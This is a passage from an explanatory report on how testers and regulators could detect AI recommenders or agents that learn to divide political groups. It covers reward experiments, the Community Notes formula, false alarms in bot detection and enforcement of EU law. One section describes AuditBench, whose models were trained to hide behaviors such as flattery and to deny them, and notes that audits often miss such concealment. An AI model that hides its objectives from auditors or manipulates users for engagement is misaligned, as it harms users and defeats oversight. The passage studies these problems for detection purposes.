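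Divisive behavior that persists under a short horizon may still not be a by-product. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, agents that counted only the next reward still learned to influence later ones, because an outer loop kept copying the best performers. A company that keeps whichever version of its ranking earns the most over several months has a similar loop, so testers would have to suspend that selection too. They should also retrain from a version that predates the behavior, using data that the suspect system did not produce, since the new system might otherwise reproduce the old one's behavior. Chance affects what a system learns, so they would need to train several copies with each reward.

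An AI agent that runs social media accounts may adjust its strategy during a campaign without being retrained. Suppose an agent gets more replies when it supports both candidates in an election. Testers could give several fresh copies of the agent the same instructions but show half of them real reply counts and the other half random numbers. If only the copies with real counts settle on supporting both candidates, they learned to do so because it brings replies. If all the copies do it, the instructions or the model's existing tendencies are a better explanation. To connect the behavior to division, the testers would also have to show that the extra replies came from conflict between the camps, not just from reaching more people.

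Testers can begin with simulated users, but the contrast between Kasirzadeh and Evans's results and Sparr's suggests that the outcome will depend on whether those users click more as they become more partisan. A test on real users would be more convincing, but it would require knowingly giving some of them a feed suspected of dividing people.

### Examining the model itself

Developers can also audit a model for hidden objectives. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for practicing such audits. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and was trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

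The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used another model to write many opening passages, which the suspect model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but did less well overall.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behavior. With the best tool, it identified more than 80 percent of behaviors that models had learned from documents describing them. The tool helped much less when models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when they had also received the stronger training against confessing. A system that learned from its rewards to cause division would not have been trained on such documents, so it might resemble the harder cases.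 An audit that finds no such strategy is therefore weak evidence that the system doesn't have one.

One of the planted behaviors, deferring to users, resembles the flattery that might push opposing groups further apart. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 runs through ordinary conversation, and in 41 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an auditing program that holds longer conversations. To detect polarization, an auditor should also simulate users with opposing views and compare the same model's answers to each, because any one of those conversations might look like ordinary politeness.

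A model's written reasoning may reveal a plan to divide people, but it can also leave out what actually determined the model's behavior.

Most recommenders produce no written reasoning, but some keep numbers that an auditor can read. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, for example, kept an estimate of the total future reward from each possible recommendation. If the estimate was highest for showing a right-wing post to a strongly left-wing user, who would rarely click on it, it must have included enough later reward to make up for the unlikely click. The auditor could not tell from the estimate whether that later gain came from changing the user or from learning about them, and would still need to change the recommender's reward to find out.

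### Measuring appeal across camps

Auditors also need a way to recognize divisive content without deciding which side is right. Community Notes, the system that X uses to add context to posts, offers one. Users write notes and rate each other's notes, and X generally displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In its basic form, the system predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

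r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

The average rating is μ, and iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate. The viewpoints of the user and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The term iₙ is the note's remaining appeal after accounting for viewpoint. The software chooses the values that best fit the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on iₙ than on fₙ, so a note that is popular with only one camp gets an fₙ far from zero and a low iₙ. A note normally needs an iₙ of about 0.40 to count as helpful.

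In the following invented example, μ is 0.25, every user is equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and users have viewpoints of −1 or 1.

| | iₙ | fₙ | Rating from users at −1 | Rating from users at 1 | Average if nine in ten raters are at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note with broad appeal | 0.45 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Note that appeals to one side | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A simple average would favor the one-sided note because most raters agree with it, while ranking by iₙ favors the note that both sides like. Swapping the signs of all the viewpoints changes nothing, so the formula treats the two camps equally.

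An auditor could apply the same method to ordinary posts and compare the ones a recommender promotes with the others it could have shown. If the promoted posts have lower general appeal and viewpoint scores further from zero in both directions, the recommender favors divisive material. The average viewpoint score could still be zero because opposite scores cancel out, so the auditor should average each score's distance from zero instead.

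The method has several weaknesses:

- A single number for viewpoint captures only the main division among raters, so it may miss a conflict within one party or over a local issue.
- The formula needs ratings from both camps, which may arrive after a post has already spread.
- Accurate information that one side dislikes can score badly, and bland or false material that both sides like can score well.
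- An operator with established accounts in both camps could have them all approve the same note and make its appeal look broad. Two-sided operations are well placed to do this.

A post's broad appeal also doesn't show how it affects polarization. Stray and colleagues' Diverse Approval ranking, which favored posts with cross-party appeal, did not clearly reduce polarization. The formula scores posts one at a time, so it can miss division that a recommender causes by choosing who sees which posts and in what order.

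### Ordinary controversy and honest argument

News events can produce much of the same evidence as a divisive strategy. During a war or an election, opinions may spread apart and many accounts may post similar things within minutes. An experiment can control for these events if both groups live through them and only their feeds differ. A comparison of opinion before and after a platform changed its ranking does not control for events that happened in between.

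Searches for coordinated accounts are especially prone to false alarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested a method that compares the meanings of posts, set to catch 80 percent of campaign channels. When each campaign channel posted four times a day, the method wrongly flagged at most 0.3 percent of ordinary channels. When the campaign was quiet and each fake channel wrote in its own style, it wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of them.

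Even the lower false-positive rate would be a problem on a large platform. Suppose 100 of 100,000 channels belong to campaigns. The method would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others, so only about one in five flagged channels would belong to a campaign. At the higher rate, it would wrongly flag more than 16,000, and only about one in 200 flagged channels would belong to a campaign.

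The errors also fell unevenly. In the search for the quiet campaign, the method wrongly flagged 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. A method that compared wording flagged 62.5 percent of Israeli channels during the June 2025 war, though that was only five of eight. Channels that relay the same news agencies naturally resemble each other. In the simulated version, the wrongly flagged channels included ordinary ones that had picked up a campaign's claims. A platform that acted on such results could punish one political community, or the people a campaign had deceived.

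Legitimate tools and publications can also present both sides. A student preparing for a debate may ask a chatbot for the best case for tariffs and then the best case against them. These requests could look much like those of the Uncle Spam operators. The operators' fake identities and hidden role in publishing the posts are better evidence of deception than the opposing arguments.

A newspaper may print articles for and against a policy, and a publisher may own both a conservative and a liberal magazine. The newspaper's readers can see both arguments and know who published them. In Nasim and Fay's simulation, opposing campaigns that reached the same agents brought opinions closer together. Investigators should therefore check whether each audience sees only its own side and whether the operator hides its connection to both. The two magazines would raise only the first concern.

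### Who can run the tests

Outsiders can run only some of these tests.

| Test | Who has the access it requires |
|---|---|
| Common control | Platforms see logins and devices, and AI companies see requests to their models; outsiders mostly see public posts |
| Matched users | Outside researchers can use test accounts, volunteers and browser extensions; platforms can run much larger experiments |
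| Changing the reward | Whoever trains the system |
| Examining the model | The developer, or anyone if the model is open |

European law gives outsiders additional access. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Services count as very large if they reach at least 45 million people a month in the European Union, about 10 percent of the population.

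The Act lists four areas of systemic risk without expressly defining the term, according to CMPF, a media research center at the European University Institute. One area covers civic discourse, elections and public security. The Act does not name polarization, but a recommender that made political groups more hostile could plausibly fall into that area. Companies must consider how their recommenders contribute to the listed risks.

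According to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, these companies must also undergo independent audits, offer a recommender that does not rely on profiling, share data with researchers and explain their algorithms to regulators. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

The duty to assess risks covers risks from a service's "design or functioning," so it appears to cover division that arises as a by-product. A regulator would not have to prove that a recommender had learned to divide people on purpose. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because shortening the planning horizon would help with a learned strategy but do little about a system that only matches posts to people's tastes.

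Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for platforms' nonpublic data to study systemic risks in the European Union. The data could help them find accounts under common control or compare what different users saw, but it does not let them retrain a recommender. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a September 2026 talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, who treated the Act's access rules as helpful but imperfect.

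Access has also depended on enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, in the first such decision under the Act. The Commission accepted X's plan on transparency and researcher access in July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, so the deadline falls in January 2027.

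The Commission has also begun to challenge companies' assessments of their own risks. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes a €200 million fine for the shopping platform Temu in a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping without properly examining its own service, including whether its recommender amplified illegal products. A company that answered questions about polarization with general research on social media might face the same objection.

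The Commission has not tested whether a feed divides people politically in any of its main recommender cases. The closest case began in December 2024, after Romania's presidential election. According to the announcement reproduced in *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, the Commission would examine TikTok's handling of election risks, including coordinated manipulation of its recommender. That case concerns outsiders exploiting the recommender, whereas a test for learned division would examine whether the recommender itself has learned to divide people.

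In 2026, the European Commission made two preliminary findings against TikTok over how its design affects users. In February, it found that features such as endless scrolling broke the rules, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false." The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, from November, objects to a feed that shows people more and more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness or body image. Similar reasoning could apply to political hostility, but the Commission would need evidence of that harm. TikTok can contest both findings before any final decision.

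Companies' published reports are unlikely to supply such evidence. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) traced four topics through 12 services' reports: age checks, generative AI, scams and guidelines on protecting minors. They point out that the reports do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

The rules now apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers. The duty to explain algorithms includes explaining how companies test them, so the Commission could ask OpenAI whether training on users' ratings makes ChatGPT more likely to agree with people on both sides. It could also ask X which versions of its ranking it rejected and how those versions affected engagement. It is less clear that the Commission could make either company retrain a system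 with a different reward.
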